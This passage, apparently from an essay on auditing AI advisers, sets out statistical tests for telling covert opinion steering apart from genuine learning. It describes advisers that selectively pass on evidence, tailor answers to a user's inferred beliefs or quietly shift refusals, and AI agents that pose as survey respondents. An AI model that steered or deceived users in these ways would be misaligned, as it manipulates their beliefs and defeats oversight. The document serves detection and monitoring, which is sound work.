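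These systems were also instructed to persuade. There is less evidence on ordinary answers, but Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) reports that chatbots' summaries of historical events shifted readers' social and political opinions without any such instruction. Dolan notes in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026) that this can happen even when the summaries are factually accurate.

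### When the effect spreads to non-users

All these comparisons assume that the adviser doesn't affect the comparison group. In a real population it usually will, because users talk to non-users. Suppose nobody's opinion would have moved without the adviser, but users move 6 points and non-users move 4 points through their friends. The auditor compares the two groups and finds an effect of only 2 points. If half the population are users, average opinion has moved 5 points, but she attributes only 1 point (half of 2) to the adviser. The other 4 points look like change that would have happened anyway.

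Spillover can also make the effect look too large. If users move 6 points and non-users move 1 point the other way because they dislike what their friends now say, comparing the two groups gives an effect of 7 points.

The auditor can fix this by comparing whole communities. If she finds similar towns where nobody has the adviser and opinion hasn't moved, she can see both the 6 and the 4. DellaVigna and Kaplan's comparison of towns captures the effect of conversations between neighbours, but if people also influence relatives in the next town, its estimates are too low.

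### When almost everyone uses an adviser

Such towns are becoming harder to find, now that OpenAI alone has more than a billion active users. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, cite a March 2026 poll in which 46% of Americans said they used AI to get news at least occasionally. Just before Britain's 2024 election, 13% of eligible voters had used chatbots for election information.

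There are still plenty of non-users to compare with when adviser use is at 46%, but at 98% those left will mostly be unusual, for example very old, very poor or opposed to AI on principle. They will also be reading posts and newspapers that advisers helped to write.

A lottery doesn't solve this. In the earlier example, winning it raised use by 40 percentage points. With 10,000 people in the lottery, half of them winners, and a standard deviation of opinion of 25 points, the standard error of the estimated effect would be about 1.25 points. If 98% of winners and 95% of losers used the adviser, the lottery would raise use by only 3 percentage points, and the standard error would be about 17 points, too large to detect any realistic effect. The auditor could instead pay a random group to give up their advisers for a few months, but those people would keep the opinions they had already formed,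 and their friends would still be using advisers.

The record of what people were exposed to also disappears. Metaxa and Engler point out that nobody can find out now what a chatbot would have answered last year to a question no one asked it then. They want researchers to put the same questions to the main systems every week and keep the answers. In their own such project, AI Watchman, GPT-5 appeared to begin refusing more questions about abortion in September 2025, while Texas was debating a bill on abortion medication, and to return to normal a week later. A similar change that lasted longer could partly replace the missing comparison group, because an auditor could check whether the trend in opinion changed when the adviser's answers did.

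She can also compare people who use different advisers, and this comparison bears on the second question as well.

### The endpoint test

If people are learning a fact, it shouldn't matter much which adviser they learn it from. Two honest physics teachers with opposite political views will both teach their pupils that light travels faster than sound. So users of advisers with different leanings should reach about the same opinions if they are learning, and different opinions if each adviser is steering them toward its own leaning.

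Suppose the auditor randomly assigns 10,000 people to two advisers, one that audits have found to lean toward nuclear power and one that leans against it. Average support starts at 0.50 on a 0-to-1 scale. If both groups are at 0.65 a year later, the advisers' different leanings made no difference. If one group is at 0.70 and the other at 0.40, average support has risen by 0.05 to 0.55, and the choice of adviser has moved each group 0.15 away from that average. This is like the counterfactual test, except that the evidence stays the same and the adviser changes. With 5,000 people in each group, she could detect a gap as small as 0.02, about four standard errors.

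She has to assign the advisers herself, because people who like nuclear power may otherwise choose the adviser that agrees with them. She should also measure the gap more than once. Two honest advisers may explain things at different speeds, but their users' opinions should converge over time, as those of the doubters and supporters did in the merging example. A gap that lasts suggests that at least one adviser is steering, but doesn't show which one. For a question such as what a reactor will cost, she can wait for the answer and see which group was closer to it.

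Existing experiments come close to this design. The Harris and Trump chatbots were told to take sides and, as expected, moved people in opposite directions, although the two figures come from different groups of voters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) randomly assigned people to chatbots from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI. But all four were told to argue for the same side of each issue, so the experiment measured how persuasive each model could be rather than which way it would have moved opinion without instructions. The same experiment without those instructions would be much closer to an endpoint test.

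A serious weakness of the test is that advisers from different companies often share a bias, as Tsirtsis and colleagues found. Two groups could both reach 0.65 because their advisers would have led them there whatever the evidence. Different endpoints are therefore better evidence of steering than matching endpoints are of learning. The auditor could add a third group that reads material chosen by a panel of engineers with opposing views. If that group ends up at 0.50 while both adviser groups reach 0.65, the advisers' agreement is no longer good evidence of learning.

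Honest advisers can also disagree because they know different things. If one was trained before a major reactor accident and the other after it, their users' opinions on nuclear power should differ. Giving both advisers the same reports would remove most of this difference.

On questions of value, two groups of users may reach different opinions without either having made a mistake. One group's adviser may dwell on the danger that nuclear waste poses to people in the far future, and the other's on how cheap electricity helps the poor today. The auditor could have the groups swap advisers for a second year. If the groups also swap positions, their opinions depend on which adviser they used last. If both groups settle at about 0.55, they may have weighed both sets of arguments, but the influences of the two advisers may also have just averaged out.

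### Dose and unrelated topics

Two easier checks help mainly with the first question. One is whether people who use the adviser more also change more. Enthusiasm for technology could explain this pattern if the auditor only observes it, but not if she assigns the amount of use at random. Hackenburg and colleagues did something similar by making some of their AI systems write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. These systems made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and moved people 4.2 points less.

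A larger dose of good teaching should also have a larger effect, so a dose-response relationship doesn't distinguish teaching from steering. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people could hardly tell when their conversation partner was making things up. If users of real advisers are no better at this, whether they learn depends almost entirely on the adviser's accuracy, and an auditor will find out more by checking the adviser's claims than by studying its users.

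The other check is whether exposed people also changed their minds on topics the adviser can't have influenced. If heavy users shifted just as much on those, something else about them probably caused the shift. Such a topic is hard to find. DellaVigna and Kaplan looked at Senate races, most of which Fox News didn't cover directly, and found that the channel raised the Republican vote share in those races by 0.7 points too. They concluded that it had shifted people's general political outlook. Without their placebo tests, the same result could have meant that these towns were becoming more Republican anyway.

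Using several topics can also help with the second question. The earlier idea was to predict opinion on 13 topics from the adviser's lean, but that lean might follow the evidence. To avoid this problem, the auditor can choose topics on which the adviser leans against the judgement of independent experts, and randomly give some people access to the adviser. If the people with access move further in the direction of its lean than the others do on every topic, they are very unlikely to be learning from the evidence the experts saw.

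## Does the disappearance of dissenting groups point to steering?

The last of the auditor's four signs is that organised groups opposed to nuclear power have almost disappeared. A group can disappear from her data without any of its members changing their minds, and those who did change their minds may have had good reasons. Even so, this may seem the most sinister of the four signs, because honest argument usually leaves somebody unconvinced.

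### Groups and spread

A population can lose a dissenting group without any change in the variance of its opinions. Suppose 80% of people cluster around 0.7 on the 0-to-1 scale and 20% around 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each group. The overall variance is 0.05. If the opposition dissolved into a continuous range of views, leaving a single bell curve with the same average and variance, measuring the variance would not reveal the change.

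Variance can also fall while the groups become easier to tell apart. If the groups moved to 0.6 and 0.4 and their internal standard deviations shrank to 0.03, the overall variance would fall by 85%, but the gap between them would grow from 5 to almost 7 internal standard deviations.

The auditor can look for groups in survey answers by fitting a mixture model, which assumes that the answers come from several overlapping bell curves, each with its own centre, width and share of the population. Fitting the model means finding the values that make the observed answers most probable. Extra curves always improve the fit a little, so she keeps one only if the improvement exceeds a set penalty. A single lopsided distribution can also look like two curves, so she should check whether the supposed opponents share views on related questions, such as nuclear waste. If only one person in a thousand belongs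 to a group, her sample of 10,000 will include about ten members, and she could easily miss the group.

A dissenting group can often be seen in people's social ties too. Community-detection algorithms divide a network into groups with more internal ties than chance would produce. Suppose opponents are 20% of the population and everyone has the same number of friends. If people ignored one another's views when making friends, about 20% of an opponent's friends would be opponents. If 70% are, the opponents form a clear community. Assortativity measures this pattern as the correlation between the opinions of connected people. It is zero under random mixing and about 0.63 in the 70% case.

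### How groups merge

In 2002 Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause published a "bounded confidence" model, in which everyone adopts, in each round, the average of all the opinions within a fixed distance of their own. Suppose that distance is 0.3, and three equal groups hold opinions of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The outer groups ignore each other but listen to the middle one, so they move to 0.4 and 0.6, and in the next round everyone meets at 0.5. Without the middle group, the outer two would never move.

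Under these rules, a slight push can make a group vanish suddenly. Suppose 80% of people are at 0.7 and 20% are at 0.3, too far apart to listen to each other. After each round, an adviser that both groups trust moves everyone a tenth of the way toward 0.7. The minority moves to 0.34, 0.38 and then 0.41, where it is close enough to listen to the majority. In the fourth round it jumps to about 0.65. The adviser had moved the minority by only 0.11 before the majority pulled it most of the remaining distance. If good news about reactors had moved the minority by 0.11 instead, the effect would have been the same, so a sudden collapse doesn't point to steering.

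### Can agreement be too good to be true?

Another argument starts from how complete the agreement is. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) considers witnesses trying to pick a criminal out of a police line-up. Based on earlier experiments, it assumes that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. It also assumes that half of all suspects are guilty and that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect is the only person who fits the description. In a biased line-up, each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect whether he is guilty or not. If every witness picks the suspect, the probability that he is guilty is as follows.

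| Witnesses, all in agreement | No line-ups biased | 1% of line-ups biased |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 79% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 88% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 59% |
| 13 | over 99.99% | 52% |

Thirteen witnesses at a fair line-up would all recognise a guilty man only about once in 4,900 tries, but thirteen at a biased one would all pick him about a quarter of the time. So when all thirteen agree, bias is the more likely explanation. The probability of guilt then falls back toward its starting value of 50%, because a biased line-up provides no information about guilt. Likewise, agreement produced by steering is no evidence for or against nuclear power.

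Gunn and colleagues find the same intuition in ancient Jewish law. They quote the Talmud's rule for the Sanhedrin, a court that used 23 judges for most capital cases: "If the Sanhedrin unanimously find guilty, he is acquitted." The Talmud's reason is that the court had to postpone sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. Gunn and colleagues' model suggests that the rule would have prevented some false convictions, though they caution that the judges talked to one another, so their votes weren't independent.

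The auditor can apply the argument to steering. Suppose steering has a prior probability of 1 in 100 and guarantees that everyone agrees, while each honest learner agrees with probability 0.95. If n people all agree, the odds of steering are

(1/99) × 1/0.95ⁿ

These reach even odds at about 90 people. With 200 people, the odds are nearly 300 to 1.

### When everyone has the same evidence

In a blog post also called *Too good to be true*, the statistician Andrew Gelman found the mathematics interesting but saw no reason to trust the result on police line-ups. The paper contains no data from real line-ups, and he suspected that its conclusion depended heavily on an assumption of independence. One reader commented that witnesses may all notice the same striking feature, such as blond hair, even if no one has done anything wrong. Another disputed the paper's account of the Talmud, saying that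 people generally take the passage to mean that a court should stay open to new evidence.

Shared features can mislead witnesses too. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) tested line-ups in which the suspect was an innocent person rated by a face-search program as the best match in a gallery of photographs. A larger gallery is more likely to contain a close lookalike. Among participants who kept their first answer, the share who picked the innocent suspect rose from 6.7% with the smallest gallery to 18.3% with the largest.

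Sometimes honest witnesses should all agree. Derek Abbott, one of Gunn's co-authors, says in the University of Adelaide's *Overwhelming evidence?* (2016) that if a suspect had held the witnesses hostage for a month, one would expect them all to recognise him.

The same possibility changes the calculation about steering. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the evidence about reactors is so strong that every honest learner accepts it, and otherwise each agrees with probability 0.95 as before. The probability that n honest people all agree is then

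0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95ⁿ

which never falls below 0.1. The likelihood ratio can therefore never exceed 10. Ninety unanimous people now raise the probability of steering from 1% to 8.5%, instead of 50%, and a million would raise it only to about 9%. If the chance of such strong evidence were 1 in 1,000, a million unanimous people would raise it to 91%.

The auditor has to judge how often honest people would agree completely on a question like this one. Nearly all of them agree that the Earth is round, but they are less likely to agree about nuclear power, where they have different interests and weigh risks differently. She could check how much dissent remained on similar questions before people had advisers. But if ninety members of an anti-nuclear association all changed sides in the same month, they probably talked to one another first, so she shouldn't count them as ninety independent pieces of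 evidence.

### When dissenters fall silent

Opponents may keep their views but stop expressing them. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, calls this preference falsification. In his model, a person has a private preference, which is how he would vote in a secret ballot, and a public one, which he expresses to others. He chooses the public one by weighing the social benefit of joining the side that seems more popular against how much he suffers from misrepresenting what he believes.

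A simple version shows what can follow. Say the social benefit of taking a side equals the share of people he expects on that side, and the benefit of honesty is 0.8 times how close his public position is to his private one. If S is the share he expects to oppose nuclear power openly, someone whose private opposition is 0.9 out of 1 will speak against it if

S + 0.8 × 0.9 > (1 − S) + 0.8 × 0.1

or if S is above 18%. Suppose everyone in the country feels this way but expects only 15% to speak out. Then nobody does, and public support for nuclear power is unanimous. If some small event raises the expected share to 20%, everyone speaks out.

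Kuran developed the model to explain why revolutions surprise people. In September 1977, sixteen months before Iran's monarchy fell, a CIA study described the Shah's position as very secure. The following spring, even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates that he expected the Shah to stay in power.

Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann described a similar process, the spiral of silence. People who think most others disagree with them keep quiet for fear of isolation, which makes their view look even rarer and silences more people. She drew on her research into West Germany's 1965 election, according to the Free Speech Center's *Self-censorship and the spiral of silence*. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018) combined 66 studies and found a significant positive relationship between how much support people perceive for their views and how willing they are to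 express them, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Proven Principles of Effective Climate Change Communication*.

An adviser could start such a spiral without persuading anyone. If its edits soften posts against nuclear power, opponents will think they have fewer allies than they do. But honest learning can also silence people, because if good evidence persuades most opponents, those who remain really will have fewer allies.

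The auditor can measure the gap between people's public and private answers with a list experiment. She gives half her sample four harmless statements and asks only how many they agree with. The other half gets the same four plus "Building new reactors is a mistake". If the averages are 2.10 and 2.35, about 25% of people agree with the added statement, although she can't tell which ones. If only 5% say so when she asks them directly, about a fifth of the population is hiding its opposition. These people haven't been persuaded that nuclear power is a good idea, so the auditor should subtract them from the majority before asking what explains it.

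### When the people change or leave the data

A group can also shrink because its members die and younger people don't join. This has little effect over two years, because only about 1% of adults die each year in a typical rich country. Even if all of them had been opponents and every new adult were a supporter, support would rise by only two or three points. Over the centuries of a long reflection, this turnover could account for the whole change.

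When opinion changes through replacement, older people keep their views and younger people start with different ones, so surveys that follow the same individuals show little movement. The young may have been better informed from the start, or they may have grown up with an adviser that would have taught them the same thing whatever the evidence. Steering of this kind would be easy to miss because the people it affected would never have held a different opinion.

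Finally, dissenters may stop answering surveys. Suppose 30% of the population opposes nuclear power throughout. At first, half of supporters and half of opponents reply to the auditor's survey. Later, half of supporters still reply but only 10% of opponents do, perhaps because they distrust polling companies. Measured opposition then falls from 30% to about 8%, even though nobody has changed their mind. Adjusting for age or education won't correct this if opponents are less likely to reply than supporters of the same age and education.

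Online groups have the same problem. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, point out that a discussion may seem more consensual because people who felt uncomfortable or unheard have left. The auditor can look for missing dissenters by recontacting earlier survey respondents and checking whether former opponents now refuse more often. She can also compare her results with a secret ballot, if there is one, or with the associations' membership lists.

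### When dissenters are persuaded

If the opponents really have changed their minds, it helps to know what honest discussion does to disagreement. Political scientists have studied this in 21 Deliberative Polls in Britain, the United States and elsewhere. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of people read balanced briefing materials, discuss an issue in small, randomly assigned groups and question experts. They answer anonymous questionnaires about their opinions before and after.

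The researchers reasoned that if people mostly responded to social pressure, groups should regularly become more uniform (homogenisation) and move toward the initial views of their socially advantaged members, meaning men and people with more education or income (domination). If people instead weighed the arguments, neither should happen consistently. The data covered 5,736 people in 372 groups, and 2,601 group-issue pairs.

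Opinions in a group became more uniform in 59.5% of these cases, but their standard deviation fell by an average of only 0.013 on a 0-to-1 scale. Groups moved toward the views of their advantaged members slightly less than half the time. Individual answers still changed by an average of 0.20, though some of that change was probably noise.

People can reconsider a great deal and still disagree, which makes the loss of a whole group look somewhat more suspicious. But the study used briefing materials that were balanced by design, so its result may not apply to people who have had two years of consistently good news about reactors. It also measured spread within small groups, so it couldn't show whether larger factions survived. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) suggests that after deliberation people selectively adopt well-reasoned arguments, which can rearrange opinion in ways that standard measures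 of polarisation may miss.

The auditor can look for this kind of selectivity among the opponents. Suppose half of them objected to the cost of reactors and half to the waste. If the only new evidence is that reactors came in on budget, it should persuade the first half much more than the second. If both halves change their minds at the same rate, the evidence about costs doesn't explain the matching rates. She should then check whether the adviser told people something true about waste that they hadn't known.

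She could also see whether dissent returns when people stop using the adviser. It does in the network model described earlier. With stubbornness at 0.3, the adviser's effect on average opinion shrinks by 30% each round after its removal, and the population drifts back to where it started. People who have understood good reasons should be more likely to keep their new view. But people also forget what they have learned, so she would need to compare how fast opposition returns with how fast people forget sound arguments from other sources. If opposition returns almost at once, the opponents had probably been hiding their views.

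### Groups that mix without changing their minds

Advisers can also break up a dissenting community without changing its members' opinions. Huq and colleagues ran 80 online sessions in which 711 Americans discussed a divisive political topic in groups of three or four. Each session had four three-minute rounds, and participants could change groups after each one. In some sessions, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested messages for participants to send. Messages from an "individual" version firmly promoted the participant's own stance, while those from a "relational" version kept to that stance but also acknowledged the other members' views and sought common ground.

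With relational suggestions, assortativity fell by 0.135 over the session, a significantly steeper decline than in sessions without AI. Individual suggestions had no significant effect on assortativity, but they increased the distance between groups' average opinions. Only 6.4% of all participants changed their stance. People with relational suggestions changed groups about as often as others, but they ended up in groups with a wider mix of opinions.

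Telling people to be cooperative didn't reproduce the effect, but the researchers tested this in a later supplementary experiment, so they hadn't randomly assigned people between it and the AI sessions. The discussions lasted only 12 minutes in total, and leaving a chat group is easier than leaving a circle of friends. Still, an auditor who looked only at the network could mistake this mixing for a loss of dissent, so she needs to measure people's opinions as well as their ties.

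An adviser might also affect dissenters more than other people without taking a side. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026) describes 50,000 simulated group discussions of 50 controversial statements. Each group had either four very similar members or seven members who varied more. Members exchanged ratings on a five-point scale over several rounds, and in some runs they also consulted a language model. A model told to be neutral and given no information about the user changed final ratings by an average of 0.123 points in the like-minded groups and 0.069 in the mixed ones.

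Grisold and Schneider suggest that like-minded people push one another toward extremes, so a neutral voice makes more difference to them. If so, a neutral adviser could weaken a close-knit anti-nuclear association more than it affects people with varied friends. But language models also simulated all the people, and their stated beliefs may not persist as real people's do. The averages also leave out the direction of each change, so random variation probably accounts for part of both figures.

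Even if the effect is real, an adviser that is always neutral may still be steering opinion. If it would give both sides equal weight no matter how well or badly the reactors performed, its pull point is fixed at the middle of the scale. The auditor could test this by giving copies of the adviser increasingly one-sided reports and seeing whether any copy stops being neutral.

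## How much the signs prove together

The auditor has now found all four signs, but can multiply their likelihood ratios only if the signs are independent. In the earlier example, with 1 population in 20 steered, one sign with a ratio of 2 raised the probability of steering from 5% to about 9.5%. Three independent signs of that strength would have a combined ratio of 2 × 2 × 2, or 8, which would raise the odds from 1:19 to 8:19 and the probability to about 30%. But if the second and third signs appear whenever the first does, they add no evidence and the probability stays at about 9.5%.

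### One pull, several signs

Fast convergence, narrowing and the loss of a dissenting group are closer to the second case, because a single pull can cause all three. In the network model of Tsirtsis and colleagues, stronger edits make opinions settle faster and can also bring them closer together. For example, if members of two equally large camps get 80% of what they hear from their own side and stubbornness is 0.3, the gap between the camps shrinks to 52% of its original size without an adviser. If each edit moves an opinion a fifth of the way to the pull point, the gap shrinks to 45%, and opinions settle within 8 rounds rather than 13, as in the earlier example. If each edit moves an opinion two fifths of the way, the figures are 40% and 6 rounds. Once the gap is small enough for a minority to start listening to the majority, the minority may disappear too, as in the bounded-confidence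 example.

So the auditor has largely measured the same pull three times. Strong news about reactors could also produce all three signs. The link between opinion change and adviser use is more independent of these signs because it compares people rather than dates, but an adviser that taught well would produce the same link.

Doctors have a similar problem when they combine diagnostic tests. *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis* reports that treating dependent tests as independent leads to incorrect inferences. Its model instead uses the probability of each result given the results before it. The auditor could do the same with the signs of steering. Among populations where opinion converged quickly, perhaps 95% of the steered ones and 90% of those that learned also narrowed. Narrowing then multiplies the odds of steering by only 95/90,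 or about 1.06, which raises the probability from 9.5% to 10%.

Three signs can even be weaker evidence than one. If the signs always appear together in populations that learn from good evidence, and do so in 40% of them, then all three will appear in that same 40%. If steering produces each sign independently 80% of the time, all three will appear in 51% of steered populations. The combined ratio is then only about 1.3, compared with 2 for a single sign.

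The auditor will rarely know how the signs depend on one another. *E-values* (Vovk and Wang, 2019) gives a rule for combining them anyway. It treats evidence as the payout from a bet against a hypothesis, here that people learned. The bet must not make money on average if the hypothesis is true. For example, if learning produces a sign 40% of the time, a fair $1 bet on that sign could return $2 if it appears and 33 cents if it doesn't, because 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × ⅓ = 1.

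If the three signs are independent, the auditor can bet all her winnings from each sign on the next, which multiplies the results and leaves her with $8. If they might be dependent, she should divide her dollar among the three bets at the start, which averages the results and leaves her with $2. Vovk and Wang prove that when the dependence is unknown, no other rule that treats the results alike improves on the average in any useful way.

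All this assumes that learning produces the sign 40% of the time. If the true rate is 60%, the auditor gains an average of 33 cents per dollar by betting against people who only learned.

### False alarms over many topics

An auditor would probably watch many topics besides nuclear power. If she watches 200 and uses a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, she should expect about 10 alarms even if nobody has steered opinion on any of them. If the topics are independent, the chance of no alarms is about 1 in 28,500.

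A 5% false-alarm rate usually covers only changes due to chance. Opinions also change when people learn something, and this can set off the alarm. If it does so 40% of the time, as in the earlier example, 200 topics on which people learned would produce about 80 alarms.

She can reduce chance alarms by dividing the 5% among the topics, which leaves 0.025% for each. To count, a change then has to be about 3.7 standard errors from zero instead of 2. This makes slight leans harder to detect. For example, the rise of 0.01 in the earlier survey example, at 2.8 standard errors, would no longer count.

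Looking repeatedly causes the same trouble. If she retests all her data after each of ten equally large surveys and stops at the first significant result, her false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 19%. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, blame such practices for much of the recent difficulty in reproducing scientific results. Betting avoids the problem if each new bet is fair given what has already happened. If people only learned, the chance that her dollar ever grows to $20 is at most 1 in 20, however often she looks. But if she divides the dollar among 200 topics, the share bet on a single topic would have to grow 4,000-fold to reach $20 by itself.

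### Steering that the signs miss

An adviser can steer people more slowly than opinion normally changes. Suppose ordinary events move support for nuclear power up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points a year, while the adviser adds 0.2 points every year. The adviser's total push grows in proportion to time, but the random changes partly cancel, so their standard deviation grows only with the square root of time. The push would take 225 years to reach two standard deviations of the random changes, and by then it would have moved support by 45 points.

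Watching many topics makes a push easier to detect, if the auditor has predicted the direction of each change in advance. With 100 unrelated topics and a push of the same size on each, the average change would reach two standard deviations in just over two years. The auditor still couldn't tell from this whether the adviser was following the evidence.

An adviser can also treat each person differently. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) describes a growing concern that language models silently adapt their answers to what they infer about a user. Its case study tests whether a model answers factual questions about political candidates differently depending on the beliefs it assumes the user has. An adviser that did this could leave committed people alone and try to sway the undecided. If it moved 6% of the population from 0.45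 to 0.55 on the 0-to-1 scale, support could rise from 47% to 53%, but average opinion would rise by only 0.006, the range of opinion would hardly change and no dissenting group would disappear. To detect this tailoring, the auditor would have to ask the adviser the same questions while posing as users of many different kinds.

Finally, steering can prevent a change that learning would have brought. If reactors were built on budget but the adviser kept support at 50%, opinion would not converge or narrow, and no minority view would disappear. In the earlier example, the absence of a sign had a likelihood ratio of one third. An auditor who multiplied three such ratios would lower the probability of steering from 5% to 0.2%, even though the adviser had completely blocked the effect of the evidence. She could detect the steering only if she knew what the evidence justified, or what people without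 the adviser believed.

### When the respondents aren't people

The surveys may also be unreliable. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built the automated respondent mentioned earlier. Each copy had an invented age, income and home state, remembered its previous answers, and imitated human typing and mouse movements. A single instruction to favour one party changed the copies' answers about candidates and the president, but their stated party affiliations stayed much the same.

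Westwood calculated that adding between 10 and 52 such respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls had an average of 1,599 respondents. He thinks polls that draw their samples from lists of addresses are probably immune, because nobody can volunteer for them.

Westwood showed that this is possible but did not show how often it happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a survey from a link is much easier than keeping a believable account on a panel that tracks its members. The journal that had published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. One of them works for Prolific, a survey platform, and another used to advise it.

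In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested 12 ways of detecting AI on 211 people who answered in person, and kept the five that people rarely failed but AI agents often did. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five, while the failure rate on seven online platforms ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed online may have been people who broke the rules, for example by pasting in answers they had looked up.

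Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes another study that found less contamination. Its detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from MTurk. Prolific funded the study and built the tool, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't test it. Both studies found the worst contamination on MTurk, so the auditor's choice of platform matters a great deal.

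Zhang and colleagues' tests overlapped, much as the four signs do. On MTurk, the best test alone flagged 37% of respondents, and all five together flagged 41%. MTurk respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as much more ethical than people interviewed in person did, but the difference was no longer significant without the flagged responses.

Contamination could produce all the auditor's signs even if nobody changed their mind. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence* notes that language models' answers can vary less than people's. Suppose 10% of her respondents are now AI agents whose answers cluster tightly around 0.65, while people's opinions still average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Measured opinion rises by 0.015, which is more than four standard errors in her surveys. The spread of opinion falls slightly, and known opponents make up a smaller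 share of the sample. If the agents say they use an adviser often, the change also seems to follow exposure to it.

Real respondents may also get help with their answers. In a pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants recruited through Prolific copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question, though some may have pasted their own words.

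### AI-written text and AI-run polls

An auditor who studies public writing instead of surveys has a similar problem. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on samples of English-language web pages first archived between August 2022 and May 2025. By mid-2025, the detector classified about 35% of new websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. These sites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other sites, and their average positive-sentiment score was about twice as high.

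Dolezal and colleagues take the greater similarity as evidence that the range of viewpoints online is shrinking. But two sites can be similar in meaning because they cover the same subjects, even if they take opposite sides. And even if the sites do express fewer views, their owners' opinions may not have changed. An auditor who treats public text as a sample of opinion might therefore conclude that opinion has narrowed, and perhaps become more favourable to nuclear power, when the difference comes from who or what wrote the text.

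*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) compares writers with their readers directly. In its studies, 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help, and 11,091 others judged the paragraphs without knowing which had been written with AI. The auditor could use the same design to estimate how far AI help distorts the opinions she reads in public text.

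The pollster may also use the adviser, for example to write questions, sort answers or fill in missing ones. *Public Opinion in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that AI can blur the distinction between measuring opinion and manufacturing it. Suppose 30% of written answers about nuclear power are ambiguous, and the adviser counts 60% of these as favourable when a fair reader would count 50%. Measured support is then 3 percentage points too high. If the same model sorts every survey, this error may cancel out when the auditor compares years, but if the pollster switches models partway through, the change in error looks like a change in opinion.

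She can correct the error by having people sort a random subset of the answers without seeing the model's choices or asking the adviser for help. If the model classes 57% of the subset as favourable and the people class 53% that way, she subtracts 4 points from the model's figure for the full set.

### A combined audit

For each sign, a test can distinguish steering from the sign's main innocent cause better than the sign alone can, but none of these tests is conclusive.

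| Sign | Innocent cause | Separating test | Remaining gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast convergence | Strong news | Compare the change with independently graded evidence | Questions of value have no agreed grading |
| Narrower range | Learning or ordinary discussion | See where opinion gathers on claims that experts rate at about 50% | Steering needn't narrow opinion |
| Change follows exposure | The adviser teaches well | Randomly assign advisers with different leans | Advisers may share a bias |
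| Dissenters disappear | Good evidence met their objections | See whether only those with the answered objection changed their minds | Some may have fallen silent or left the data |

A better audit would combine these tests, with predictions registered in advance. The auditor would measure the adviser's lean on each topic and have independent experts judge the evidence. She would then file the topics, expected directions, measures and alarm threshold with a third party, so that she couldn't search 200 topics and three measures of spread for something that looks suspicious. She would include topics on which the adviser leans against the experts, as in the earlier test.

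Next she would randomly assign users to different advisers. The endpoint test does this with advisers from different companies, but one company could also vary a single instruction in its own adviser. Tsirtsis and colleagues removed Grok's guideline about challenging mainstream narratives, but only in their own tests. X could remove it for a random half of consenting users and survey both halves later. This would show whether the guideline changes what people believe as well as what Grok writes.

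The third part is a group that agrees to do without advisers. People who volunteer for this are probably unusual, so the auditor should recruit everyone first and then choose by lottery who gives up the adviser. Comparing this group with adviser users can reveal a change that the adviser prevented and that all four signs missed. For example, good news might raise support for nuclear power to 80% in this group while support among adviser users stays at 50%.

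She would also survey the same people repeatedly and in private. Repeating the survey would show whether people had changed their minds or different people were answering, and it would let her run the excess-movement test. Privacy would let her ask for opinions people might hide in public. In-person interviews would be best. *Public opinion trends in American society* says worries about AI respondents become "virtually nonexistent" in the face-to-face interviews of two long-running US surveys. But people who take many surveys may come to differ from those who don't, so she should compare her panel with a fresh sample each time.

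If an alarm sounds, the auditor would have reviewers read a random sample of conversations on the topic and compare them with a list of evidence drawn up by independent experts. In the earlier merging example, the adviser passed on all nine favourable reports about reactors but only three of the nine unfavourable ones. A user who hears about two favourable reports has no reason to be suspicious. But if 200 conversations mention two reports each, about 100 of the 400 mentions will be unfavourable, compared with about 200 from an adviser that passes on everything equally. Two hundred conversations are enough because the selection is so lopsided, whereas finding the slight lean in the first example took thousands. The auditor would also rerun the test in which copies of the adviser receive opposite files of evidence.

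These parts together are stronger evidence than the four signs because they can fail for different reasons. Suppose the three opinion signs count as one, with a likelihood ratio of 2, and users of different advisers reach different opinions in 80% of steered populations and 10% of populations that learn, for a ratio of 8. Suppose also that reviewers find missing evidence in 60% of steered cases and 5% of honest ones, for a ratio of 12. If the three are independent, their combined ratio is 192, which raises the probability of steering from 5% to 91%.

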